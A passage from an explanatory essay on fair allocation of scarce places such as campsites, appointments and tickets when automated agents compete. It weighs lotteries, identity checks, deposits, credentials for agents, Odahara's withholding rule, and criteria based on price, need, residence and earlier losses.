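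Hakimov and colleagues therefore require applicants to give a name that nobody can change later, and the office to check it at the appointment. If the camper's other 199 entries are under false names, he can't use or sell the places they win. That leaves him one useful entry in 399, so flooding the draw has halved his own chance along with everyone else's. Removing the speed advantage and fixing the names are both necessary. Without fixed names, a scalper could flood the draw and sell what he won, and if speed were still rewarded, people would give him their real names and pay him to be fast.

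The check at the gate removes the profit but not all of the harm, because about ten campsites would still go to false names and stand empty. A refundable deposit discourages this, since the camper loses the deposit on every place that nobody claims. But a deposit alone doesn't stop scalping in a race. In one of Hakimov and colleagues' examples, 20 people want 15 appointments, and each person values an appointment at between 10 and 100. A scalper who pays 100 to enter and a deposit of 2 per slot still sells about 14 appointments at 28 each, for a profit of 259. With both a deposit and batch booking, the scalper stays out.

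Public offices can check names with little extra work because they see everyone's papers anyway. The American Economic Association notes that the system is unlikely to work for major concerts and sporting events, where checking is too burdensome. For the 2018 football World Cup, FIFA collected applications and drew lots for the most popular matches, but scalping continued. Hakimov and colleagues suggest checking a few randomly chosen ticket holders and refusing entry to anyone whose name doesn't match. Checking is easier at a campground, where staff can ask for identification when campers arrive.

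Identity checks also exclude people without documents and deter those who don't want a booking site to know who they are. A camper who falls ill can't pass her place to a friend. And the checks don't prevent honest people from entering as a group. If ten of the 200 applicants are friends who want to camp together, the chance that at least one of them wins is about 66 percent, compared with 10 percent for someone on her own. The campground could prevent this by making each party name all its members and enter once, but it would then have to check every member's identity.

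A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to limit each person to one entry without collecting names. A trusted body issues the credential after checking that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one. When she enters a draw, the website learns only that she is a person who hasn't entered before. This equalises the number of entries, but it can't show that a person is at the keyboard, since she can let her agent use the credential. Someone could also buy or borrow other people's credentials, so the campground would still need a way to stop resale.

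Speculators can overwhelm a lottery even if each enters only once and honestly, provided the prize is valuable and easy to sell. In the 1980s, the US Federal Communications Commission awarded many licences for cellular telephone networks by lottery. Entering cost little compared with what a licence was worth, so a great many speculators applied with no intention of building a network, and many winners sold their licences. A ban on resale would have given speculators less reason to enter, but an identity check alone would not have, because they could apply under their own names.

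### A queue that admits agents

Identity checks can also allow for agents. Queue-it's *Redefining Access & Fairness for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a trial the company ran with Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese firm that works on digital identity, and Meeco, which makes digital wallets. The companies announced the trial on 24 July 2026 and say it lets agents take part without an advantage over people.

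In the trial, a user asks an agent to find a product in high demand, then confirms what it found. The user then approves a digital credential that gives the agent a verified identity and a mandate to act for them. The agent joins the queue under the same conditions as the people in it and completes the purchase when its turn comes.

This would help the bus driver, who could take part during her shift without overtaking anyone. It would also give the campground someone to hold responsible if an agent misbehaves, which the campground lacks when an agent poses as its user. But it would leave out people who have no digital wallet or don't trust one.

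The only account of the trial comes from companies that sell the technology, and it describes a demonstration with no measured results. The companies don't report how many people or agents took part, or whether one user could authorise several agents. An agent that overtakes nobody in the queue might still be faster at the checkout, as Cloudflare found with bots. Agents also have little reason to identify themselves if they can pass as people and go faster. The system would work only if the allocator could catch most of the agents that didn't identify themselves, or if a random draw removed the advantage of speed.

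### Withholding the good

Sometimes the allocator can't tell one person from another at all. Odahara designed a rule for this case that ignores the number of accounts. Each account puts up a commitment between 0 and 1, such as a deposit for a concert ticket, without seeing the others. Only the highest can win, and what happens to it depends on the second-highest:

- If the second-highest is low, the leader gets the ticket and the deposit back.
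- If it is in the middle, the leader gets the ticket but loses the deposit.
- If it is high, the leader loses the deposit and nobody gets the ticket.

Here the seller refuses to sell if the second-best offer is too high, because that is a sign that the leader may be an automated entrant. In an ordinary auction, the seller may refuse because the best offer is too low.

To see why, suppose there are two real fans, and the most each can commit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One account commits the full 1. If it belongs to a fan, its only rival is the other fan, who commits more than 0.9 in 10 percent of cases. If it belongs to an automated entrant, its rivals are both fans, and at least one of them commits more than 0.9 in 19 percent of cases. A runner-up above 0.9 is therefore nearly twice as likely when the leader is an automated entrant.

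Suppose also that the ticket is worth 1.5 to a fan and 0.95 to the entrant. Under Odahara's formulas, an account that commits 1 gets its deposit back if the runner-up is below about 0.54, and doesn't get the ticket if the runner-up is above about 0.86. An entrant would win the ticket 74 percent of the time, which is worth 0.70 on average, but would also lose its deposit 70 percent of the time, so its average gain would be zero. A fan who made the same commitment would win 86 percent of the time, lose the deposit 46 percent of the time, and gain about 0.84 on average.

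With these values, the seller withholds the ticket in 2.9 percent of all cases. The fans are still 4.7 percent better off than under the best rule that always gives the ticket to the leader, because the seller can return more deposits. If the entrant valued the ticket at 0.75 or less, the seller would never need to withhold it. If the entrant valued it at more than 1, no rule of this kind could keep the entrant out without sometimes withholding the ticket.

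If the rule works, the entrant stays away, so every ticket the seller withholds would otherwise have gone to a real fan. That fan has put up the largest deposit and followed every instruction, yet loses both the ticket and the money. Fans who lose can forfeit their deposits too. The rule also favours fans who can put up more money, and Odahara measures success by the total benefit to fans, not by how evenly they share it.

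The result also depends on the strong assumptions that all fans value the ticket equally and more than the entrant does, and that the seller knows how many fans there are and how their limits vary. Even then, the entrant does equally well by staying out or taking part, unless opening an account costs it something. Speed doesn't matter under this rule, so a camper whose agent makes one attempt for her does just as well as if she made the same commitment by hand.

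### Price, need, residence and earlier losses

The allocator can also decide who has the best claim to a place, and stop treating all applicants alike.

| Criterion | What the allocator does | What it makes more equal | Who newly loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Raises the fee or holds an auction | Everyone faces the same price | People with little money |
| Need | Asks for evidence and favours the strongest cases | How well people's needs are met | People who can't document their need |
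| Residence | Admits or favours people with a local address | Chances among residents | Outsiders, and residents without a fixed address |
| Earlier losses | Gives extra entries to people who have lost before | Results over several draws | Newcomers and occasional applicants |

A price makes speed almost irrelevant, but many allocators keep their fees low on purpose. Hakimov and colleagues report that among Chinese cities that limit the number of cars, some auction vehicle licences and others hold lotteries, and that economists have proposed combining the two. A campground could combine them by auctioning five sites and drawing lots for 15, which would raise money while leaving most places open to people who couldn't win an auction.

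Need is the most attractive criterion for hospital beds or emergency housing, but it is hard to judge. An agent can write a persuasive account of hardship in seconds, so the allocator has to ask for documents. That can drive away the neediest people, as it may have done when American disability offices closed. Hakimov and colleagues suggest a milder version, giving people with urgent needs extra entries in a draw. If 20 of the 200 campers had three entries each and the others had one, the chance of a place would be about 23 percent for those 20 and would fall to about 8.5 percent for everyone else. Misjudging someone's need would then harm the others much less than if the neediest always won.

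A residence rule is easier to apply. A town that reserves its swimming lessons for residents needs only proof of address, which an outsider's agent can't honestly supply. The rule is reasonable where local people pay for the pool, but much harder to defend at a national park, which belongs as much to people who live far away as to those nearby. It also doesn't remove the advantage of speed, so residents with agents would still beat residents without them unless the town held a draw.

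Giving extra entries to people who lost earlier draws would address the complaint of the camper who loses every month and starts again from nothing. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving each applicant one entry for each round she has waited. If the camper had lost five draws and everyone else was new, she would have six entries and about a 46 percent chance of getting one of the 20 places, while each of the others would have just under 10 percent. Her advantage would shrink as others built up entries.

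This could bring back a race in another form. If an agent can apply every month without any effort from the applicant, people will enter January draws they hope to lose so that they have more entries for July. The campground can discourage this by cancelling the extra entries of anyone who wins and turns the place down, but only if it can recognise the same person from one draw to the next. Waiting lists already encourage people to apply long before they need a place. Hakimov and colleagues mention the one for rented flats in Stockholm, where the wait has reached 20 years and parents put their newborn children on the list.
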